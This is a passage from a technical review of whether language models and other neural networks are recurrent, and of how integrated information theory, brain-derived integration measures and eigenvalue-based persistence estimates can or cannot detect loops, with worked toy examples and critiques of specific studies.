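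Φ is even harder to compute. A network of six units can have up to 63 subsets with their own causes and effects, and up to about 9 × 10¹⁸ relations among those subsets. One six-unit network in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* has 24 such subsets and more than 600,000 relations. We can use a formula to add up the relations without listing them, but we still have to find the subsets.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, point out that artificial systems avoid one of the difficulties with brains, because their designs determine the transition table. They propose to estimate φs by testing only the most promising states and cuts, or by random sampling. Researchers have used similar shortcuts before, but haven't systematically worked out how large the errors are. Errors matter most near zero, where a small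 one can put a system in the wrong category. Software can quickly check whether every unit has a path to every other, even in a network of millions of units. If any pair lacks such a path, φs is zero, so only systems that pass this check need an estimate.

### The choice of units and time steps

The value also depends on what counts as a unit and how long a step lasts. If the two-unit loop is observed only at every second tick, each unit's value goes to the other unit and back between observations, so each unit appears to copy itself. Whole minus parts is then 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits. φs also drops, from 2 ibits at one tick to zero, because neither unit affects the other over two ticks.

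The theory's rule is to use whichever description gives the highest value, which for the loop means steps of one tick. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that this involves choosing how to divide the system into components, how long a step lasts, and which states to distinguish in each component. A full calculation would have to cover every combination of these choices, and they report that nobody has investigated how to do this. Nobody has calculated the theory's quantities for a realistic model of any physical system either.

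Barrett and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that the formulas give no answer for some descriptions of a system. The formulas require the current state to determine the probabilities of the next one, which fails when a description leaves out something that carries information forward. If a researcher tracks only A in the two-unit loop, A's next value depends on its value one tick before the current one. The probabilities then depend on what the researcher assumes about A's history, which the theory doesn't specify. They conclude that the calculation is not well defined for brains, because brain activity, as usually described, depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

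The result for a language model can depend on how the model is described, because a single forward pass has no loop, but the model and its growing text together do. A researcher who applied integrated information theory strictly would reject both descriptions, because neither describes a physical device.

### The program and the chip

The theory applies to physical causes, so the object to measure is the chip. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a four-unit target system with a 117-unit computer that simulates it. The computer holds the target's current state in memory, looks up the next state in a stored program, and takes eight updates to simulate one step. It can reproduce the target's sequence of states for as long as the target runs.

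The four-unit target is a single complex. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero, and Marshall and colleagues report that it breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When they replaced the target with a different four-unit system, the target's causes and effects changed substantially, but the computer's stayed simple. Treating groups of the computer's components as larger units didn't restore the target's structure. The researchers attribute the result to bottlenecks, which force the computer's activity through a few central components, and argue that a larger computer of the same design would have the same problem.

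The computer contains many loops, since its memory cells hold their values from one tick to the next and its clock runs in a cycle. The proof that feedforward systems have zero integrated information therefore doesn't apply to it, or to the chips that run language models. A diagram of an ordinary transformer gets zero because it has no loops, whereas a chip running the transformer would get a low value because of how the chip's parts are connected. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) holds that the software makes no difference, and adds that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be conscious.

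Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, two of the theory's leading advocates, gave a simpler reason for expecting a low value, which is that each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the computer. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recounts this argument and then disputes their conclusion. Sparse dependence can't fully explain a φs of zero, because each unit in the six-unit ring depends on only one other, yet the ring is a single complex. Sparse connections do limit Φ, which is 7.65 ibits for the ring and 6,747 ibits for a six-unit network with richer connections.

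Findlay and colleagues analysed a computer of 117 units, not a modern AI chip, so extending the result to real hardware depends on the argument about bottlenecks. Marshall and colleagues leave open what would happen on a neuromorphic chip, which imitates the brain's parallel wiring, and plan to study one. If such a chip turned out to have high Φ, moving a language model between the two kinds of chip could change the result under the theory without changing the model's output. Φ would then be useless for determining whether the model's own computation is recurrent, even if the theory is right about consciousness.

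### A value for the model and its text

Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, try to define integrated information for the program instead. They agree that there is none to measure in a single forward pass, so they analyze the generation loop. They treat the growing text as the system's state and apply a version of the whole-minus-parts measure to successive states.

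Miyanishi and Mitani call any consciousness suggested by this measure superficial, for two reasons. First, the model's state is also its next input. A brain has to turn its state into speech or movement before it can affect the outside world, whereas a generated token is already outside the transformer and comes back as text. Second, the process separates into a transformer, which scores the possible tokens, and a sampling method, which chooses one. Either can be removed without disrupting the other, which they think is untrue of the brain. They conclude that a model could score highly while lacking the causal power over itself that the theory requires.

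Miyanishi and Mitani trained GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019, both to predict text and to increase this measure. The measure rose as prediction improved, but its value was negative. They suggest that GPT-2 doesn't have enough causal power to behave like a conscious agent. But the measure can also be negative just because the parts repeat each other's information, as parts of a text often do. Suppose two units always hold the same random bit and each keeps its value from one tick to the next. The whole carries 1 bit forward and so does each part, so subtracting the parts from the whole gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

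The link with prediction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Miyanishi and Mitani derive it by assuming that the measure is far above zero, and the values they found were not. Even a large positive value would not have shown that the model loops, because the same kind of formula gives the two-unit chain a positive value. The loop through the text is real, but it is clear from the generation procedure without any measurement.

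## Brain measures of integration applied to language models

Nobody can calculate Φ for a patient, because that would require putting a living brain into every possible state and recording what it does next. Neuroscientists instead use measures that need only a recording of brain activity, sometimes after a single disturbance. These measures also require little enough computation to use on a language model. But unlike φs, they are not guaranteed to be zero for a feedforward system.

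### The echo of a magnetic pulse

To measure a person's perturbational complexity index, an experimenter sends a magnetic pulse into one region of the cortex and records the response across the brain. Software marks each place and moment with a 1 if the response stands out from the background and a 0 if it doesn't. As Virmani and Nagaraj explain, the index is the normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting pattern, a measure of how well it compresses.

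Lempel-Ziv complexity counts the phrases needed to build a string. Reading from left to right, the algorithm ends each phrase as soon as it forms a sequence that hasn't occurred before. The string 0101010101 splits into 0, 1 and 01010101, so its count is three. The last phrase runs to the end of the string because it only repeats earlier digits. The string 0110100111 splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and 111, so its count is five. To compare strings of different lengths, researchers can multiply the count by log₂(n)/n, where n is the number of digits. For a long string, the result is close to 1 if the digits come from fair coin flips and close to 0 if they follow a simple pattern.

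The response to the pulse compresses well if it stays near the target, because most of the pattern is then 0, or if the whole cortex responds in unison, because every region then repeats the same sequence. The index is high only when the response spreads widely but differs from place to place. Virmani and Nagaraj report that the index is high in wakefulness and low in non-REM sleep, and that researchers have also tested it on people under anaesthesia and on patients who had emerged from coma. Virmani and Nagaraj object that the index's inventors never showed how its values correspond to amounts of integration and differentiation.

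Lempel-Ziv complexity can also be computed without a pulse. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) cites findings that the complexity of spontaneous brain activity falls under the anaesthetic propofol and rises under psychedelic drugs. But a high value measured this way may only mean that the signal is noisy, since random strings score highest.

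### Persistence and metastability in GPT-2

Ugail and Howard applied two other brain measures to GPT-2 Medium, a transformer with 24 layers. One is the Hurst exponent H, which describes how long fluctuations in a signal persist. To estimate H, they replaced the signal with its running total, cut it into windows of s time steps, subtracted the best-fitting straight line from each window and calculated the typical size F(s) of the remainder. If F(s) grows in proportion to s^H, H is the slope of log F(s) against log s. Unrelated fluctuations give an H of about 0.5. H is typically between 0.6 and 0.8 in waking brains, and anaesthesia moves it towards 0.5 or above 1.

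The other measure, metastability, describes how much a system's parts move in and out of step. Filtering each of N channels leaves a slow oscillation, whose position in its cycle at time t is the phase θᵢ(t). The degree of synchrony is

R(t) = |(1/N) Σ exp(iθᵢ(t))|.

R is 1 if all the channels are in step, and 0 if, for example, two channels are exactly opposed. Metastability, M, is the standard deviation of R over time. M is 0.5 if R spends half its time at 1 and half at 0, and 0 if the channels always stay in step. Anaesthesia and brain injury reduce M.

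Ugail and Howard ran GPT-2 15 times in each of five conditions. In each run, the model generated 256 tokens, and they recorded 128 numbers per token, 32 each from the hidden states of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 (a block is one layer of the model). Three conditions used the intact model. One used reasoning prompts, another used prompts that asked the model to repeat a word or phrase, and the third used reasoning prompts with very random sampling. In the other two conditions, they damaged blocks 20 to 23, in one by removing attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) and in the other by adding noise to the weights. They combined the two measures into an index, Ψ′, which gives equal weight to M and to how close H is to 0.7, each standardised across all 75 runs.

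| Condition | H | M | Ψ′ (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| Very random sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noise in weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

H is in the waking range in every condition, even when GPT-2 is prompted to repeat "hello" 256 times. An ordinary feedforward transformer can therefore match a waking brain on this measure while doing something trivial. Ugail and Howard also took the target of 0.7 from waking brains, so a high Ψ′ partly reflects a resemblance to waking brains that they built into the index.

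The metastability values could be due to chance. Even if N channels had random, unrelated phases, R would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about √((4 − π)/(4N)). For 128 channels, that is 0.041, almost exactly what Ugail and Howard found. The match doesn't prove that the channels were unrelated, but Ugail and Howard ran no control that could rule this out, such as shifting each channel by a different number of tokens before calculating M.

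Ugail and Howard's statistics are also inconsistent. They report that only one of the four comparisons with reasoning, the one with very random sampling, remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They give an F statistic (the ratio of variation between conditions to variation within them) of 3.75, but the means and standard errors in their table imply about 23. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

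The damage results show where a loop affected the measurements. Damage to blocks 20 to 23 can affect blocks 1 to 10 only by changing which tokens the model generates and then reads, because later blocks don't feed into earlier ones within a forward pass. Using only blocks 1 and 4, Ugail and Howard measured 0.444 for the model with heads removed and 0.196 for the intact model. They attribute the higher score to changes in the text or to the measure's sensitivity to depth. If both models had read the same text, the recordings from these blocks would have been identical.

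### Information that only the whole carries

In human vision, neither eye alone provides the depth information that comes from combining their two views. Information that is available only from several sources together is called synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to separate it from other kinds. The information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target Y has four parts:

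I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy.

Redundancy is what either source would provide alone. Ordinary information theory supplies only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers must choose a definition for one of them. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y), which makes synergy

I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}.

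Suppose X₁ and X₂ are random bits, and Y is 1 only if they differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If X₁, X₂ and Y are always identical, redundancy is 1 bit and synergy is 1 − 1 = 0. The first case needs only one two-input logic gate and no loop.

Integrated information decomposition extends this method to systems that change over time. The current states of two parts are the sources, and their next states are the targets. Each of the four kinds of information can become any of the four at the next step, which gives sixteen combinations. One of them is persistent synergy, which is information available only from the two parts together, both before and after the step.

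This separation avoids repeatedly subtracting shared information, which can make a whole-minus-parts measure negative, as Miyanishi and Mitani's was for GPT-2. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) point out that this problem gets worse as the number of parts grows, so such a measure can miss synergy in a large system.

But even persistent synergy doesn't require a loop. Suppose an outside source picks a random bit S and keeps it for a whole run. At every step it sends unit A a new random bit, and sends unit B the same bit if S is 0 or the opposite bit if S is 1. Neither unit's value alone helps predict the next step, but together they reveal S, which determines whether the units will match again. Over many runs, this gives 1 bit of persistent synergy, although the two units have no effect on each other or on their own future. The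 text a language model reads could have a similar effect, because it influences many components at once and its subject usually stays the same from one token to the next.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In the human brain, synergy is concentrated in networks associated with complex thought, while redundancy dominates the areas that handle sensation and movement. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, found a similar arrangement in language models. They ran models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on 60 prompts, ranging from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue. For each of the 100 tokens in a response, they recorded the magnitude of the vector that each attention head produced. In a fourth model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead measured experts, the sub-networks that the model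 selects from for each token.

They calculated persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads and averaged the results for each head. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and took the difference between the two ranks. Heads in the middle layers were relatively synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were relatively redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from different stages of training, this pattern was absent at first and appeared gradually.

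The Pythia result is the most useful control for the question of recurrence. Every snapshot of the model had the same wiring, with no loop inside a forward pass, yet the pattern went from absent to strongly brain-like during training. Learning can therefore produce the pattern in a feedforward network. But the ranks don't measure how much synergy a model has. Some heads would rank highest even if every head had almost none, so we can't use ranks to determine whether one model is more integrated than another.

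Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the synergistic heads matter to performance:

- **Removal.** Removing the most synergistic heads first changed a model's predictions more than removing heads in random order.
- **Noise.** Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding it to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads did the least harm.
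- **Training.** When they trained half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, choosing the most synergistic half gave the best results. The advantage was about 1.4 standard deviations over a random half and 5.0 over the most redundant half. Supervised training on worked examples showed no such difference.

These results suggest that the middle layers are important, but not necessarily because of synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in those layers, while the random heads they were compared with come from every layer. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would be a better test. Neither comparison would show that the model is recurrent, because a component can be essential to a model without being part of a loop.

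Riedl and Rosas also point out that the study is limited because it measured synergy only between pairs of heads. Three heads can carry information together that no two of them reveal. A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources because the number of terms grows so fast, and a large model has hundreds of heads.

### Estimating Φ from hidden states

Two other projects tried to calculate the quantities of integrated information theory from a model's hidden states. In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) fed four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) questions from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend, along with people's answers. Li then took hidden states from twelve layers of each model. Better answers did not reliably produce higher values of Φ, as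 they should have if Φ tracked something like conscious understanding. Li concluded that the hidden states showed no statistically significant sign of consciousness.

Each hidden state contained 4,096 or 8,192 numbers, far too many for an exact calculation. Li compressed them to four and set each to 1 if it was above its average and 0 if below, which left 16 possible states. Li then treated each token as a time step and counted how often one state followed another. Many answers were too short for this, so Li joined answers together and added paraphrases written by other language models.

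This procedure can't show whether a model loops. Each of the four units is a mixture of thousands of numbers, so it doesn't correspond to any component of the model. Li observed the transitions rather than setting the units directly, so the text can create apparent influences between them. Li also replaced each answer token's hidden state with a weighted average of the question's hidden states, calculated outside the model, so the sequence under study was partly Li's own construction.

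In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) adapted Li's method to reward a model during training. Rewarding Φ worked poorly. Rewarding only intrinsic information, without testing cuts, made responses up to 31% shorter at similar accuracy. In one example, a model solved a word problem about pets in 42 tokens instead of 151.

To calculate Φ, Akbari and colleagues assumed that every unit was connected to every other. This assumption puts loops into the description before any measurement, so a positive Φ could just reflect the assumed wiring.

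### Tokens or layers as time

A brain's activity changes continuously during a recording, but a transformer has no equivalent time course. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that transformers "permit multiple temporal interpretations" and chose to count each generated token as a time step. Studies by Ugail and Howard, by Li, and by Akbari and colleagues also used tokens as time.

When tokens are treated as time steps, a feedforward network can appear to have memory. Suppose a unit outputs the average of some quantity over the last ten tokens, as an attention head could. Successive outputs share nine of their ten inputs, so their correlation is 0.9 even if the tokens are unrelated, although the unit never receives its own output. When the model generates text, each new token is fed back as input, which also links successive time steps. None of these measures separates this effect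 from that of overlapping inputs.

Researchers could instead treat layers as time, but would get very different answers. A recording from GPT-2 Medium would last only 24 steps, however long the text was. Ugail and Howard's metastability measure uses oscillations lasting about 7 to 20 steps, so the recording would contain fewer than four full cycles. Their longest window for calculating H, 32 steps, would not fit. Hidden states would probably seem very persistent, since each layer only adds to them.

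Persistent synergy between heads would be undefined, because each head belongs to one layer and would act at only one step. In a looped transformer, the same head acts several times in a forward pass, so researchers could calculate this synergy. They could also calculate it for an unrolled copy if they treated the copied heads as one head. The measure would then depend on how they labelled the heads, and they would need to know the design to choose the labels.

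### Missing comparisons

None of these four projects measured a recurrent language model alongside an ordinary one. Pigozzi and Levin (2026) came closest in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained neural networks, some feedforward and others with a recurrent component, to control simulated robots and play simple games. They used integrated information decomposition to calculate causal emergence, the information that the whole network gives about its future beyond what its parts give. They asked whether changes in this measure over time moved in the direction of higher reward.

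The two kinds of network did not differ significantly in how well these changes lined up with reward. Pigozzi and Levin did not compare the amount of causal emergence in the two kinds, so that may have differed. The networks also had slightly different numbers of parameters. Even a feedforward agent was part of a loop, because each action changed what it observed next, much as each token a language model generates changes its next input.

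Two of the most useful controls for language models would be fairly simple. Scrambling the order of the input tokens would show how much of a measure comes from the structure of the text. Neither Ugail and Howard nor Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tried this. Comparing otherwise similar models with different numbers of layers would show how much comes from depth. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested models of several sizes, but rescaled the ranks within each one, which removed any difference in overall level between models. Ugail and Howard tested only one model and did not include an untrained version of it.

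### A pulse inside a transformer

Ugail and Howard discuss the perturbational complexity index but didn't calculate it for GPT-2, and none of the other teams calculated it for their models. An engineer could imitate its procedure by changing one hidden state and recording which others change as a result.

In the toy transformer with four layers and three tokens, changing the layer-1 hidden state for "The" can affect nine hidden states, those in layers 2, 3 and 4 at all three tokens, and each may respond differently. In a model with many more layers and tokens, the response could spread widely and be hard to compress, so the index could be high even without a loop.

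Where the echo appears is more informative than how complex it is. Suppose the engineer changes the top-layer hidden state for "The" and keeps the rest of the text fixed. In an ordinary transformer, this can alter the prediction made at "The" but nothing at "cup" or "fell", because no later column reads from the top layer. If the top layer passes its state to the next token, the change can affect both later tokens. An effect at a later token, in the changed layer or a lower one, would show that the model has step recurrence.

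Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues keep the text fixed in their removal experiment by feeding the damaged model the tokens that the intact model generated. The same method would make a pulse test possible on any model whose hidden states an engineer can change. The test would not detect layers that repeat within one forward pass, because an unrolled copy would respond identically.

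## Recurrent and feedforward networks trained to equal accuracy

Vision neuroscientists have compared recurrent and feedforward networks on the same task for years. The visual cortex has many feedback connections, but for a long time the models that best predicted its activity were almost entirely feedforward. This raised the questions of what the feedback connections add and which feedforward network would make a fair comparison.

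### Images that take the brain longer

Kar et al. (2019) looked for images that the brain might need recurrent processing to recognise. They tested monkeys, people and AlexNet (an eight-layer feedforward image classifier) on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well on 149 control images.

They then recorded from 424 sites in two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. For each 10 milliseconds of activity, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object. The classifier reached the monkeys' accuracy a median of 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge image. The neurons started responding to both kinds of image at almost the same moment, so a late-arriving signal does not explain the delay. About 24 milliseconds of the delay remained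 when the researchers equalised low-level image properties such as contrast.

AlexNet's activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses at around 100 milliseconds, but less than 20% later, when the answers to many challenge images emerged. This drop doesn't establish that loops produced the late responses, because feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted them 5.8 percentage points better than eight-layer networks such as AlexNet did. CORnet, a shallower network with recurrent connections, also predicted them better than the eight-layer networks did. Kar et al. suggest that the deeper networks partly approximate an unrolled version of the brain's loops.

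A late answer is therefore evidence of extra processing steps, which could come from either more layers or more passes through a loop. In monkeys, the evidence for loops also includes anatomy and a masking experiment, in which a scrambled picture replaces the image and is thought to disrupt recurrent signals. Early masking harmed recognition of the challenge images more than recognition of the control images, and the difference disappeared when the image stayed on screen for 267 milliseconds.

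### Equal size, equal computation or equal steps

A recurrent network can be compared with a feedforward network that has the same number of weights, does the same amount of arithmetic or takes the same number of steps. These comparisons give different results. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) made all three comparisons, using a recurrent image classifier in which each layer also received its own previous output.

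Spoerer and colleagues compared a recurrent network with a deeper feedforward network that had the same number of weights, 28.9 million. The recurrent network classified 64.4% of the photographs in the ImageNet test correctly, and the feedforward network classified 62.7%. But the recurrent network did more arithmetic per image because it used its weights repeatedly. The researchers then let it stop once its confidence reached a threshold, which they set so that its average amount of arithmetic equalled that of a feedforward network. This almost eliminated the difference in accuracy.

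The third comparison used a stack made by unrolling the recurrent network, with the same sequence of computations but separately learned weights in every layer. This stack had 212.7 million weights and was more accurate than the recurrent network. The recurrent network's advantage at equal size therefore came from needing fewer weights, and a larger stack could overcome it.

The recurrent network did beat the stack at predicting how quickly twenty people sorted 96 pictures into animate and inanimate things. The prediction was based on the number of steps each network needed to become confident. The better prediction isn't a behavioural sign of a loop, because a stack with the recurrent network's weights copied into it would have become confident at exactly the same steps. The difference came from what the networks learned, since only the recurrent network had to use the same weights at every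 step.

Larger surveys also give little reason to expect accuracy to show whether a network is recurrent. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested 15 networks on images made harder by hiding parts of objects, cluttering the background or scrambling the image. Networks with more weights did better, but recurrence made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for size (p = 0.34). Fifteen networks are too few to rule out a modest effect, but an effect that small would not help determine whether a single network is recurrent.

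### Persistence and the effect of input

If accuracy can't reveal a loop, a researcher can hold it constant and measure something inside the networks. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) does this with a measure of how long activity persists. It describes a brain area or network with a linear model:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise.

Here x(t) is a list of activity values at time t, and u(t) is the external input. The matrix A describes how the current state affects the next one, and B describes how the input does. The measure is the size of A's largest eigenvalue, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which A multiplies a particular pattern of activity at each step.

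The one-unit loop used earlier to check the unfolding argument is the simplest case. While its value stays above zero, A is 0.5 and B is 1, so its eigenvalue is 0.5 and any disturbance halves at every step. A disturbance would take between six and seven steps to halve if the eigenvalue were 0.9, and would never fade if it were 1.

Noise in the recordings biases the estimate of A obtained by regressing each recorded state on the one before it. Suppose a unit keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and receives a small random push, so that its values have a variance of 1, and suppose the electrode adds unrelated noise that also has a variance of 1. The recorded values have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, so regression gives 0.9 / 2 = 0.45, half the true value. Dividing the covariance between values two steps apart, 0.81, by the covariance for one step gives the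 correct value, 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9, because the electrode's noise is unrelated between steps and so affects neither covariance.

Subspace identification applies a similar idea to many units at once. It predicts a stretch of future activity from a stretch of past activity and input, extracts a short list of numbers from the predictions to serve as the system's hidden state, and fits A and B to that state. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare systems that can be recorded only in part. In these systems, an input may reach an unrecorded unit first and affect the recorded ones a step later, so a simple regression mixes the effect of the input with the system's own dynamics. Huang and colleagues simulated networks with 20 dimensions, recorded two, and checked how well each method grouped networks with the same B. On a scale where 1 is perfect, subspace identification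 scored 0.83 in a sample run and simple regression scored 0.19.

Huang and colleagues applied their method to trained recurrent networks and to recordings from rats. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to another kind of recurrent network, using simple regression instead of subspace identification. In both cases, the researchers already knew that their systems were recurrent and wanted to know how similar they were, which is a different problem from detecting whether a system is recurrent.

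*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* first tests the estimator on simulated systems. For a true eigenvalue of 0.60, subspace identification returned 0.600 or 0.601 regardless of input strength, while simple regression gave estimates as high as 0.671. Both methods could fail when the input depended on the system's own state, and sometimes returned values above 1.

The study's other measure divides up the variation in the next state. R² is the fraction of that variation that a prediction explains:

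- **Input share:** R²(next state, predicted from the input)
- **State share:** R²(next state, predicted from the current state and the input) − R²(next state, predicted from the input)

The study calls a system input-dominated if the input share is larger, and autonomous-dominated otherwise. These labels don't correspond to feedforward and recurrent, because a recurrent system can get either one. If the one-unit loop receives unrelated random inputs and has no cut-off at zero, a weight of 0.5 on its own past gives a state share of 0.5² = 0.25 and an input share of 0.75, so the loop is input-dominated. Raising the weight to 0.9 increases the state share to 0.81, which makes the loop autonomous-dominated.

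### Three sets of brain recordings and five language models

The study applied these measures to three existing sets of recordings from animals making decisions. In the first, rats decided whether to wait for a reward. In the second, monkeys mentally navigated between landmarks they couldn't see. In the third, rats heard clicks on the left and right and had to choose the side with more.

The study gave the five language models (Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) statements that could be checked only through an unstated intermediate fact. It treated the last 12 tokens as time steps, the hidden states at a given layer as x(t), and the tokens' input embeddings as u(t).

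| System | Input share | State share |
|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex (waiting) | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex (navigation) | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Rat frontal cortex and striatum (clicks) | below 0.08 | about 0.27 |
| Five language models | 0.48–0.56 | 0.26–0.33 |

All three brain datasets were autonomous-dominated, and all five models were input-dominated. But the models' state shares are about the same as those of two of the brain datasets. The models differ from those two in input share, which depends on how completely the researcher can describe the input. For the models, u(t) was the literal input compressed to eight numbers, whereas for the brains it was two numbers calculated from the task, which leave out everything the recorded neurons receive from the rest of the brain. If the neurons' recent activity predicts this missing input, the method counts it in the state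 share.

The study tested how much its results depended on the number of dimensions used to describe the input. Reducing the description from eight dimensions to two lowered the input shares of the two smaller Qwen models from 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.19 and 0.20, which changed both models' labels to autonomous-dominated. Expanding the description for the rat orbitofrontal cortex from two dimensions to eight raised its input share only from 0.086 to 0.138 and left its label unchanged. The difference between brain and model therefore holds when both descriptions have eight dimensions. But the rats' eight dimensions are all functions of time and the offered reward, so they still contain much less of the actual input than the models' eight do.

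A positive state share isn't evidence of a loop, because the overlap between successive tokens' inputs can produce one in a transformer, just as it can produce positive values on the brain measures of integration.

When the rats in the click task committed to an answer, the largest eigenvalue rose from about 0.90 to about 0.93. The moment of commitment came from an earlier analysis of the same recordings, which had inferred it from the clicks, the rats' choices and their neural activity. The median rise within a session was 0.016, and the value rose in 75 of 115 sessions. The scientists who made the recordings had already reported a shift at this point from input-driven to internally generated activity, so this result confirms theirs with a different estimator. The evidence is weaker across animals, since the median rise was positive in only 9 of 12 rats (p = 0.15).

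A rat has to remember its choice until it can act on it, whereas a language model is done once it has produced the answer. Any difference between them when they commit to a choice could therefore come from the task as easily as from the architecture. To separate the two, the study included another experiment in which all the networks had the same task.

### Six architectures and one task

The experiment used two forms of a simulated click task. In the always-on form, the clicks continued until the end of the trial, and in the delayed form, they were followed by a silent period. The three recurrent architectures were a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM; the last two use learned gates to control what they retain. The three feedforward architectures were a multilayer perceptron that received a window of recent input, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer.

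The study trained each architecture from six random seeds, then repeated the experiment with six new ones. It fixed the design, the measure and the decision rule before calculating any eigenvalues. It counted a network as committed when the probability it gave to one side passed 0.9 and never fell below 0.5 again. It then estimated the largest eigenvalue twice, from the eight time steps before that moment and from the eight starting at it, and compared the change between the two groups.

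| | Always-on task | Delayed task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first set of seeds | 94.3–94.9% | 92.6–93.2% |
| 18 recurrent against 18 feedforward networks, first set | p = 0.013 | p = 0.00013 |
| Same test, with commitment timed by an ideal observer, both sets | p = 0.21 and 0.13 | p = 0.0026 and 0.000061 |
| Recurrent architectures above every feedforward one, by median | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The eigenvalue rose more in the recurrent group in all four runs, with p at most 0.013. But treating the 18 networks as independent cases overstates the evidence, because networks that share an architecture tend to behave alike. The last row avoids this by comparing one median per architecture, taken over its twelve seeds. On the delayed task, the recurrent medians ranged from +0.008 to +0.116 and the feedforward ones from −0.017 to +0.003, so the groups did not overlap. There are only 20 ways to divide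 six ranked architectures into two groups of three, so even complete separation can't give a p-value below 0.05.

On the always-on task, the recurrent and feedforward groups overlapped. The convolutional network's rise (+0.044) was smaller than the LSTM's but larger than those of the other two recurrent architectures. The result also depended on how the study defined commitment. The difference was no longer significant when the study used the moment at which an ideal observer of the same clicks would have been confident, which is the same for every network.

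The delayed task gives a clearer result, but the recurrent and feedforward networks may have solved it in different ways. During the silence, a recurrent network has to keep its choice in its state. The feedforward networks still had the clicks in their input window, so they could recompute the answer at every step. The rise in the eigenvalue may therefore indicate that a network relies on stored state rather than recomputing from its input. This matters for language models because an ordinary transformer can also use attention to access earlier text.

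None of the feedforward networks was an unrolled copy of a recurrent one. Such a copy would have had the same eigenvalue as the recurrent network if its layers were recorded in order, so matching accuracy is not enough to show that a high eigenvalue requires a loop. Among these six architectures, training tended to produce more persistent activity in the recurrent ones than in the feedforward ones, at least on the delayed task. However, the gap between +0.003 and +0.008 is too small to classify an unfamiliar network with any confidence.

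### A chain that remembers without a loop

Activity can persist without feedback. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) demonstrates that a network can hold a memory by passing activity along a chain of stages. Take a chain of four units in which the first receives the input and each of the others copies its neighbour:

s₁(t+1) = u(t), s₂(t+1) = s₁(t), s₃(t+1) = s₂(t), s₄(t+1) = s₃(t).

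In a four-stage chain, a single input of 1 produces the states (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1) in turn, and then disappears. A chain of K stages holds the input for K steps, even though no unit's output ever returns to that unit, directly or through other units.

The state share can't distinguish this chain from a loop. If the inputs are random and unrelated, the current state determines three of the next four values and the input determines the other. The state share is then 0.75 and the input share 0.25, so the chain is autonomous-dominated. With K stages, the state share is (K − 1)/K.

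In principle, the eigenvalue distinguishes them. Applying A K times moves any state off the end of the chain, so A^K = 0. If A multiplied some nonzero pattern by λ at each step, K steps would multiply it by λ^K. The result has to be zero, so every eigenvalue λ of the chain must be zero.

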